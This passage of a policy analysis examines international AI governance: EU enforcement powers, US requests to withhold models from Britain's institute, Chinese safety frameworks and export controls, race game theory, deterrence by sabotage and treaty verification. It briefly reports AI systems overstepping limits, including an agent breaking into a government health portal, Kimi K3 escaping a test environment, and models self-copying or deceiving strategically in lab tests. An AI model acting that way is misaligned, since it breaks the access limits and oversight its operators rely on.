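Most of the formal steps on record are preparatory. The Commission issued guidelines in July 2025 on which models and companies the rules cover. On 1 August, it and the member states confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to comply. The Commission does not appear to have fined a provider or ordered a model off the market under these rules. Four months is a short time for a first case, because the Commission has to send a company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine. Requests for information can also stay confidential, so the AI Office may have done more than the public record shows.

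It is harder to judge whether the EU has enough technical skill. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside help with AI safety, with separate contracts for CBRN and loss of control. That figure is not directly comparable with the £120 million that Britain has just added to its institute's budget, because the AI Office also has its own staff. Even so, the EU seems to have put more of its effort into legal powers than into testing.

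### When the supplier's government withholds a model

In September 2026 the US government asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* describes the aim as securing American systems before partners received the models. The day before the news broke, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June.

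As far as is known, this was only a request, without the legal force of the June letter to Anthropic, but Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not supply Claude Mythos 5.1, saying the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release. De Zoete cited this when he told a parliamentary committee that his staff still saw some of the world's most capable models early. An American official told Politico that the White House had followed the same policy with every new frontier model. If so, the Americans had presumably finished with Astra before the British began.

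Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the Telegraph, write that access resumed after 17 days. That figure is the time between two newspaper reports, on 24 September and 11 October, and the institute had already been without Mythos 5.1 before the first report. It is unclear whether the institute has since received that model.

Leading laboratories now release models every few weeks, so a seventeen-day delay could use up most of the time the institute has to find a flaw in the biology safeguards and get it fixed before release, when testing is most useful. If the model reaches only American organisations, as Mythos 5.1 did, British users face less immediate danger from it, but the institute also learns less about what attackers will soon have.

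According to Anthropic, EU bodies had no access to Mythos 5.1 either. The AI Act would not have helped them much, because its duties apply to models that a provider places on the European market. A company that releases a model only in its home country, or uses it only internally, largely avoids those duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from a model's distribution and another company builds the model into a product for sale there, the second company becomes responsible as the provider. This closes a loophole, but it may make a small European firm responsible for a model it did not help train.

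| What happens to the model | What Britain can do | What the EU can do |
|---|---|---|
| The company sells it locally but refuses to let officials test it | Persuade the company, or warn ministries and the public | Demand information and access, then fine the company |
| The company does not offer it locally | Ask for access as a favour | Ask for access as a favour, since the Act's duties mostly do not apply |
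| The supplier's government forbids access | Negotiate with that government | Negotiate; a fine would punish a company for obeying its own government |

The EU's strongest sanction is to take a model off its market. This is useful against a company that wants European customers, but it has no effect if the US government has already barred the company from serving them.

European law gives better protection when a developer is reluctant to cooperate, and companies, not governments, cause most everyday problems of access. A developer that sells in France without explaining its tests risks a large fine, while in Britain it risks only embarrassment. Britain's approach is faster. Developers value its institute's results, so they can give it a model weeks before launch without an official having to open a proceeding. The two approaches would probably work better together, with a legal right to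 test models on sale and a team good enough that companies invite it in before launch.

The American request also weakened Britain's diplomatic position. Burnham had spent that week at the United Nations presenting his country as an "honest broker", with the institute in a leading role. Britain is less convincing in that role if it sees American models only after the United States has finished with them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would have the institute do more work that needs nobody's permission. It could help British testing companies meet a common standard and develop ways to verify what AI agents have done. Institutes in several other countries already use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software. Such work would keep the institute useful if its access to models were cut off, but ministers would not learn from it whether the newest model can help someone make a weapon.

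### Company help and British independence

The companies that Britain wants to oversee now also supply it. At face value, OpenAI and Anthropic would provide up to two-thirds of the AI Biosecurity Lab's £300 million. In 2025 the government also signed memorandums of understanding with both companies on using their models in public services and on security research. Reid reports that the lab's announcement included praise from Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs at Anthropic and was previously the prime minister's AI adviser. Readers of the lab's future reports could reasonably wonder whether anyone had softened the findings, though none of this shows that anyone has.

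The worry is less serious for the lab than it seems, because the lab's job is to detect outbreaks and develop treatments. It has no power over its donors and, on present plans, will not certify their models as safe. Without the credits, it would probably have to buy access from the same companies. The Cabinet Office says the lab will be an independent non-profit organisation with a scientific advisory committee, but some of the committee's members will come from industry and the government has yet to name any of them.

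A more likely problem is that free credits will shape the lab's choices. If its scientists build a system for spotting outbreaks around one company's model, switching to a better or cheaper one later will take time and mean giving up the free credits. Their work could also easily turn up evidence that a donor's model gives dangerous answers about pathogens, which they may hesitate to publish. The government could reduce both risks by publishing the terms of the gifts and requiring the lab to pass any such evidence to the AI Security Institute.

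The institute is publicly funded, but it depends on the companies for access to new models, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism of earlier ones. Its record of candour so far is fairly reassuring. Its staff have reported breaking the safeguards of every system they tried, and its directors have told the prime minister that current safety methods may not be good enough. But outsiders cannot see what the institute chose to leave out, and the temptation to withhold criticism will grow if access becomes scarcer.

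The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's proposal for a separate regulator would help with this. The institute could keep its close relations with developers, while officials who receive nothing from those developers decided whether a model may go on sale. A legal right of access would help even more, because a company could no longer punish the institute for an unwelcome report by withholding its next model, but neither measure would bind the White House.

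## China's case for state supervision at home and open access abroad

China has its own leading AI developers, so its government can inspect and restrain them without another state's permission. The government wants to spread AI through the economy while keeping it safe, and it objects when other countries cite safety as a reason to withhold the technology.

China set out this position in a diplomatic text, the Global AI Governance Initiative, in October 2023. The text gives equal weight to development and security, insists that AI remain under human control, and says every country has the same right to develop and use it. When the Biden administration restricted exports of AI chips and model weights in January 2025, China's commerce ministry accused it of stretching the idea of national security and obstructing other countries' trade with China, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes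 U.S. restrictions on AI exports* (2025). That July, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, whose members would share technology and write rules together.

A similar argument about growth appears in domestic policy papers. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), an AI safety report from a state research academy, argues that industry can grow well only with safety built in.

This position appeals to governments without a frontier developer, and the June order gave them another reason to favor it. But in October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own.

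### The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0

Chinese regulators gave their fullest account of the dangers in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released on 15 September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the Cyberspace Administration, China's most powerful AI regulator, guided the work. Its standards committee, TC260, issued the text with the national computer emergency centre, and companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed.

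The drafters warn of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". They fear that terrorists could get such knowledge from AI systems that search documents to answer questions. One remedy they propose is to keep sensitive material about these weapons out of training data. This suits open-weight models, because a user who removes a model's refusals still cannot easily recover information that was never in its training data. It does less to limit systems that search documents, since they can retrieve the missing material from elsewhere.

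The drafters want people to keep the final decision at critical stages in case AI systems act against their operators' wishes. They suggest "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. A shutdown button is a sensible precaution, but it works only if the system cannot disable it.

"Loss of control" has a wider meaning in these texts than in most Western technical writing. In the passage on weapons, it means that dangerous knowledge spreads beyond anyone's control. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese literature. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, can also mean security, and officials use it for politically sensitive content too. A Chinese official's promise to prevent loss of control could therefore refer to a system that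 resists its operators or to technology that reaches the wrong people, and a foreign negotiator should ask which is meant.

Sheehan and Singer consider the framework the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. It warns that defects in a published model will spread to everything built on it, and that criminals will find it easier to train "malicious models". It proposes only to assess more carefully how such flaws spread, which would not stop a criminal who already has the weights.

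The framework is not binding, but it may still have practical effects because Chinese standards bodies move quickly. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) led to a draft plan for technical standards within four months, and some of the resulting standards, on labelling AI-generated content, are already in force. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the second version sorts risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious. Ten days after its release, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the grading system into a formal standard.

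### Binding rules, emergency planning and biosecurity

China's binding AI rules are mostly about content. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep its output politically acceptable, and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. Sheehan and Singer expect content to remain the priority among the nearly thirty risks in the framework.

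This system could help against chemical and biological misuse, because officials who already assess chatbots before launch could also test them on pathogens. It is less useful against loss of control, because the 2023 rules do not apply to a model that a company develops or uses internally without offering it to the public in China.

Other laws are more general. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to monitoring AI risks and strengthening supervision. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI safety among the risks officials should monitor. The Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, requires approval or registration for higher-risk biotechnology research. It regulates laboratories and researchers, so it might catch someone trying to work with a pathogen, but not if they only ask a chatbot about it.

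In early November 2026, China's economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

### Tests by Chinese laboratories

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a risk framework for frontier models with two thresholds for each danger. A model that crosses the "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it crosses the "red line", the developer should suspend its deployment or development.

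The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models against these lines and found that none crossed a red line. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for copying themselves or for strategic deception. On biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone, and they called for more detailed study. Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones are probably more capable.

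Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had reported a more alarming result in December 2024. They gave two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, the tools and instructions to copy themselves. Meta's model succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. This is evidence that the models can copy themselves, but not that they tend to escape, because the researchers had asked for the copies.

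Chinese companies have published less material of this kind. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments through an industry alliance to test models and set up safety teams. The commitments do not specify a level of danger at which a company must stop.

Chinese experts also discuss both dangers with foreigners. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists participants from Huawei, ByteDance, Ant Group and Shanghai AI Lab, and Pan Xudong, who led the Fudan study. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (鲁, 肖 and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua collection on the misuse of AI by non-state actors, followed meetings with the Brookings Institution and a Swiss mediation group in Munich. One chapter is about whether China and the United States can contain this risk.

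### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

Publishing a model's weights gives away something very expensive to produce. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, explains that Chinese companies started behind the Americans and gave up some revenue by using openness to win trust, users and a reputation abroad. Foreign users also run open models on their own computers, which presumably helps developers who are short of chips.

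Open-weight models give other countries a degree of independence that American companies rarely offer. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) notes that businesses using these models gain more control over costs, data and deployment, although they do not necessarily receive the training data.

The supply of new versions is less certain. According to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, Chinese laboratories supply nearly all of the world's up-to-date open models. If China stops publishing new ones, the copies other countries hold will gradually become outdated.

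The same openness conflicts with the concern about weapons knowledge. If a Chinese company published a model that gave serious help with a pathogen, Chinese supervisors could punish the company but could not contain the model. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, points out that this is a general problem with open weights. Transpacifica argues that Chinese officials cannot be very worried about the security risks, because they have the power to limit open releases and have not used it.

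That inference is reasonable, but officials might have concluded that no Chinese model was yet dangerous enough. They could also hope that removing weapons data from training will be enough. Shanghai AI Laboratory's result on biological risk was uncertain, so they have little reason to be confident of either.

### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of export bans and restrictions. The commerce ministry said it proposed the additions because dangerous technology could reach non-state actors and because AI must always remain under human control (statement reproduced by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*, 2026). Its main example is AI that writes and alters malicious code.

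The law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out the details. The ministries would ban exports of AI tools that generate malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and of models trained on the state's most sensitive data. They would require a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

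- its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities.

ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold by 20 October, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four models exceeded two trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. The third condition, based on rankings, is the loosest because the rankings can cover usage, training efficiency or safety as well as performance. A model could need a licence because it was popular or unusually safe, which suggests the ministries are protecting valuable technology as well as guarding against danger.

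None of the AI entries in Akin's list depends on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or would resist its operators. The proposal would separately ban the export of techniques for giving pathogens new abilities, but the ministries would not control a chatbot that might explain those techniques.

The effect on foreign users depends on how they get the model. The table applies the ministry's explanation to a model above one of the three thresholds.

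| How foreigners get the model | Proposed treatment | What they keep if the supply stops |
|---|---|---|
| Through an app or a connection to the developer's servers | No export licence | Nothing |
| From the developer's own cloud abroad | Licence, possibly automatic | Nothing |
| As a private copy on a customer's computers abroad | Licence that officials could refuse | The copy |
| As weights that the developer publishes openly | Automatic licence, more or less on request | The copy, which anyone else can also download |

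This order is backwards as a way to prevent misuse. A foreign health ministry that wanted a private copy under tight security could face more scrutiny than a company publishing the same weights for everyone, including terrorists. The order makes more sense as protection for trade secrets, since a company that publishes its weights has already chosen to give away most of the secret. ChinaTalk places the rules on frontier models among those that mainly protect intellectual property.

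China's proposal, unlike the American order of June, would also leave foreigners free to use its models remotely. This makes it much more permissive for anyone who only needs a chatbot. Yet it uses the same computing threshold as the American rule that Beijing condemned in January 2025.

The new controls were still only a proposal in early December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). A temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies has applied since 16 October, but it has not stopped open releases. Within a week, state media announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda &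 Neal, warns companies not to treat the proposed automatic licences as existing exemptions, because the final rules could differ.

Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is not cutting off the supply of open models but has made clear that it can. Any government that planned to escape American control by using Chinese models could keep its old copies, but Chinese officials would influence whether it got new ones.

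### Companies begin to hold back

Some Chinese developers have become more cautious without waiting for the final rules. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights in August. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship model.

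Alibaba's decision is weak evidence of concern about safety, because it had already kept an earlier top model closed, apparently for business reasons. Cuts to cyber abilities are stronger evidence, because they make a product less useful to some customers. The companies also had a practical reason to make these cuts, since the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

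Biological risk has so far prompted warnings more than changes to models. At an event in Hong Kong in November, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that the cyber ability of models, "and soon the bio ability", would become strong enough to do real harm. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, also showed a control problem when it broke out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, though it did not try to attack other companies' websites.

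### Real concern or a way to slow a rival

One reading of all this is that Chinese leaders are worried about the risks and are building rules to address them. Sheehan and Singer see support for this in how the Cyberspace Administration released Framework 2.0. Officials presented it at a domestic cybersecurity event, even though the UN General Assembly was meeting the following week, and Chinese standards bodies started work on it at once. There would have been little reason for either step if the aim were only to impress foreigners. Sheehan and Singer add that China still gives development more weight than risk, both in practice and in speeches.

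In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) take the opposite view of China's diplomacy. They argue that China would gain if everyone slowed down because it is behind in foundation models and hardware. They also expect China to cheat on an agreement, knowing that American courts would enforce it in the United States but the Communist Party would not enforce it in China. In their view, the World AI Cooperation Organization would let China write the rules and collect other countries' technology.

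The two authors base the charge of cheating mainly on China's record in trade agreements and on German and Soviet violations of arms treaties. These are reasons to insist on verification, but not evidence of China's conduct on AI. The article also cites a 2025 espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude against about thirty targets. The campaign shows that Chinese agencies attack others with AI, but not that Beijing is unconcerned about terrorists doing the same, since governments often fear others having weapons they use themselves. The authors disclose that Claude largely wrote the part of the article that contains the passages on the campaign and the proposed organisation.

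The October proposal gives the sceptics better evidence. The commerce ministry promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so joining would bring commercial benefits as well as a say in safety rules. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say one aim is to keep core technologies in the country. The new registration requirement also covers sales of Chinese technology to foreign owners, after Chinese authorities reversed Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore.

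A government can fear AI-assisted attacks while also wanting to keep its best technology and hoping that talks will slow a competitor. But the evidence of China's concern is much stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. On cyberattacks, China has proposed an export ban and companies have altered their products, while the evidence on biological weapons consists mostly of advice. China also stayed out of the 2024 Seoul agreement to define thresholds for severe risks, and joining would have tested its willingness to accept specific limits. It could still show that its concern extends to weapons knowledge by making the automatic licence for open weights depend on a biological safety test, which would burden its own companies without slowing an American rival.

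## The case for limits agreed between states

In September 2026 Trump told reporters that the Chinese "want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Advocates of agreed limits think this kind of suspicion is the danger, because each government speeds up in case the other does, which leaves developers less time for testing. Yet both countries would suffer from an engineered pandemic or a system nobody could stop. A treaty could give each government some assurance that its rival will hold back too.

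### The race as a two-state game

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two states each decide whether to speed up AI development or hold back. A state that speeds up alone gains 4 points of advantage, and its rival loses 4. If both speed up, neither gains an advantage. Each state that speeds up also adds a 10% chance of a catastrophe in which both would lose 20 points, an expected loss of 2 points each. Each state therefore does better by speeding up, whatever its rival does, but if both speed up, each can expect to lose 4 points that it would have kept if both had held back.

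| | B holds back | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −6, B: +2 |
| **A speeds up** | A: +2, B: −6 | A: −4, B: −4 |

If B holds back, A gets 2 by speeding up and 0 by holding back. If B speeds up, A gets −4 by speeding up too and −6 by holding back. A therefore speeds up whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Both end up with −4, when they could have had 0 by both holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

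The trap depends on how bad the leaders think the catastrophe would be. If each state would lose more than 40 points in it, slowing down is the better choice whatever the rival does, so a state should do so even without a treaty. If they think there is no risk, they gain nothing by slowing down together. An agreement is most useful between these extremes, which is one reason people who disagree about the danger also disagree about treaties.

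Verification makes cheating less attractive. If each state can see the other speeding up and follow before a gap opens, a cheat who is noticed ends up with −4 instead of +2. If the chance of being noticed is *q*, cheating is worth 2 − 6*q* on average, which is less than zero once *q* is above one-third. Inspectors could therefore miss some violations, but they would have to be quick, because a finding that took a year would come several model releases too late. A cautious government might also insist on a much higher chance of detection than one in three, since it loses 6 points whenever its rival cheats unnoticed.

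The game also leaves out everyone except the two states. A terrorist with a copy of an open-weight model is not a party to any agreement, and a third country could catch up while the first two wait.

### Slower development or a halt

Some supporters of limits would keep building more capable systems, but more slowly. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* called for this in July 2026. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. A company cannot take the other two steps alone, as the game would predict. A slower pace could also benefit companies that are already ahead, so a government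 would have reason to check whom the details favour.

Others want a halt. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), organised by the Future of Life Institute and signed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, drafted a treaty for this purpose in 2025. It would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, which would rule out new models on the scale of today's leading ones. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in Congress, wants lawmakers to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027.

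People who want to slow AI development and people who want to ban superintelligence need different things from a treaty. Governments could agree on a slower pace and adjust it as they learn, and a small violation might not matter much. A ban on superintelligence would have to stop even a state that believed one successful violation would give it lasting dominance.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, share this fear of a race in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), but they do not rely on a promise to slow down. They expect that a state would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. It could begin with covert interference in a training run, move on to cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and in the extreme case bomb the data centres. They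 call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that the great powers are already roughly in this position.

In the game, a credible threat of sabotage removes the 4 points for getting ahead alone. Speeding up alone is then worth −2, even before counting the damage from sabotage, so both states hold back without signing anything. To make the standoff more stable, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states say in advance what they would attack and keep data centres away from cities. They also propose securing chips and model weights, much as states secure the materials for weapons of mass destruction, because threats of sabotage do not deter terrorists.

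The deterrence strategy avoids the problem of trust, but states still need to know what their rivals are doing. A missile launch can be detected before the missile does any damage, whereas a decisive advance in AI might look from outside like an ordinary commercial training run. A state that mistook a commercial project for such an advance could start a war. Spies could also miss a project that needed little new hardware. Inspectors would provide some of the same information as spies with less risk of escalation, so an agreement that allowed inspections might make deterrence safer.

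Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November 2026 in which, VOA reports, he found it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. If he is right, deterrence could at most delay the problem, because stopping a rival from building such a system does not make one controllable.

### The written record between Washington and Beijing

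China and the United States have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about incidents, but neither has agreed to limit what it builds.

The earliest understanding was a narrow one reached in 2024, when Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. The next step came at the Beijing summit in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on relations with China, said the delegations would set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models, according to Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Such a protocol would be directly relevant to chemical and biological misuse, but Bessent's promise was oral. China announced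 an intergovernmental dialogue after the summit, but the United States had issued no similar statement when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

Chinese and US officials held a first exchange on AI in September during trade consultations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes it as candid and constructive. Both governments then published short texts at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. The texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical. Both announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and an agreement to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while China's State Council said "in November 2026".

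The two sides did not quite agree on what to call the subject. The White House said the leaders had settled on "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Beijing's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" and kept "AI" in its own text. The difference probably matters little, since American agencies now use "super intelligence" for all AI.

The passages on AI set no threshold, require no model testing and grant no right of inspection. They also do not mention chemical or biological weapons.

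### What officials added in November

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest public account of the dialogue's purpose. In prepared remarks in New York, he said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange goes beyond the September texts, but it was one government's expectation, and sharing testing methods would not oblige anyone to act on the results.

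Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific economies. Xi said the two countries should work more closely together against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported at the time that the White House had not yet published its own account.

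The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should "always be involved" in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems. The presidents may have reached a real understanding, but so far Bessent's account is the only public evidence of it.

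*Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), a reposted Epoch Times story, reports that Trump told reporters he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". He also said that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" but did not specify them. At the summit, he had rejected "any form of globalist regulation". These statements are compatible if he means that each country will regulate its own companies, but then a treaty would have nothing to verify.

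The United States and China continued to compete throughout. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, including chips they rent remotely. In the CNBC interview, Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. An official who believes this will not want those laboratories to slow down, even if the dialogue goes well.

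### Who calls whom, and about what

The incident channel addresses a realistic problem. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche imagined AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, much as OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems. He wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A quick call might prevent retaliation, but a government that had ordered the attack could also call and blame a runaway agent. The caller would therefore need to offer evidence, such as the agent's logs.

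Nobody has said publicly what counts as an incident or what notice each side must give the other, as *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) observed in September. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether "incident" covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Wu's examples might not cover a model that gave a terrorist useful advice on a pathogen.

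The military understanding is just as vague. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. Both presidents might count it as human involvement if a commander approved a whole operation once and left every later strike to software.

The next round of the US-China AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*), but its outcome was not public in early December. Three days before the scheduled round, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested in the Chinese magazine Caixin (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026) that it cover what developers must do before they release a system. That would be a sensible next step because each government could impose such duties on its own companies without having to trust the other with its models.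 Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### Two weapons treaties

If governments want binding limits, they can learn from the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Both already prohibit making the weapons they cover, with or without AI, and require member states to stop people on their territory from doing so. A treaty on AI misuse would mainly have to add duties for companies whose models might help someone make such weapons.

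The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997. Its members declare their relevant facilities, including civilian plants that handle certain chemicals, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects them. In 2023 the organisation confirmed that members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country, though none is known to have done so.

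The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped found it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years. Negotiators later drafted an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. Biology is hard to inspect because laboratories can use much of the same equipment for vaccines and for weapons, and can grow a small amount of a pathogen into a large one.

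AI could help analysts spot suspicious outbreaks or research. But DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warn that governments may refuse AI-based checks because they fear espionage or distrust algorithms they cannot examine. A violator could also use AI to disguise its work or fabricate evidence against a rival. DiEuliis and colleagues consider the convention insufficient and want enforceable responses to violations and standards for restricting high-risk models.

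Like chemical production, training a frontier model takes a large and conspicuous plant. One possible limit is 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in China's export proposal. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second in training, so a single chip would need about 2.9 million days to reach that limit. To reach it in 100 days, a state would need about 29,000 such chips and around 40 megawatts of electricity. Satellites and power records could help to find a site of that size, and the few companies that make advanced chips could say where they had sent them.

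Inspectors who locate a data centre still need a way to check what its chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed one in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would then check the snapshots on a random sample of chips against that record. A large secret run would probably leave a snapshot on at least one of the sampled chips. The chips would need tamper-resistant software, and states would have to track where chips went so that nobody could build up a hidden stock.

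Other features of the chemical treaty suit AI less well. Inspectors can confirm that a chemical stockpile has been destroyed, but watching a model being deleted doesn't show that no copies remain. Running a trained model also takes far fewer chips than training it, so misuse after training is harder to detect, more like work in a small biological laboratory than production at a chemical plant. A limit on computing power would miss many specialised biological models. And by the 1990s most governments had concluded that chemical weapons were not worth keeping, whereas Washington and Beijing both see frontier AI as a source of wealth and military strength.

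### Would only the honest keep the agreement?

The usual objection is that a treaty would slow the countries that obey it and help those that cheat. Dodge and Hochberg make this argument about China, and the Soviet programme shows that it can be right even for a banned weapon that every government publicly condemns. Inspectors do not fully solve the problem. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and later used chemical weapons again.

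Supporters can reply that the two examples differ. The Soviet Union hid its programme under a treaty that had no inspectors. In Syria, inspectors removed most of the declared arsenal and investigators later attributed several attacks to government forces, so other states knew Syria was cheating, though they failed to stop it. In an AI race, knowing may be enough, because the honest side can start building again. To do so, it must keep its chips, staff and unreleased research ready, which makes a pause easier to accept than a permanent ban. A cheating state would also need thousands of chips, which the other side might be counting.

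This reply weakens over time. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability, a cheat needs half as many chips, and the limit has to come down. Inspectors would then have to cover smaller and smaller sites, many of them doing ordinary business. The reply also depends on tools that nobody has yet tested between rival governments. For now the objection is strong against a halt, where one undetected violation could be decisive, but much weaker against shared testing methods and incident warnings, because a state loses very little by honouring those if the other does not.

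## How far AI raises the chemical and biological danger

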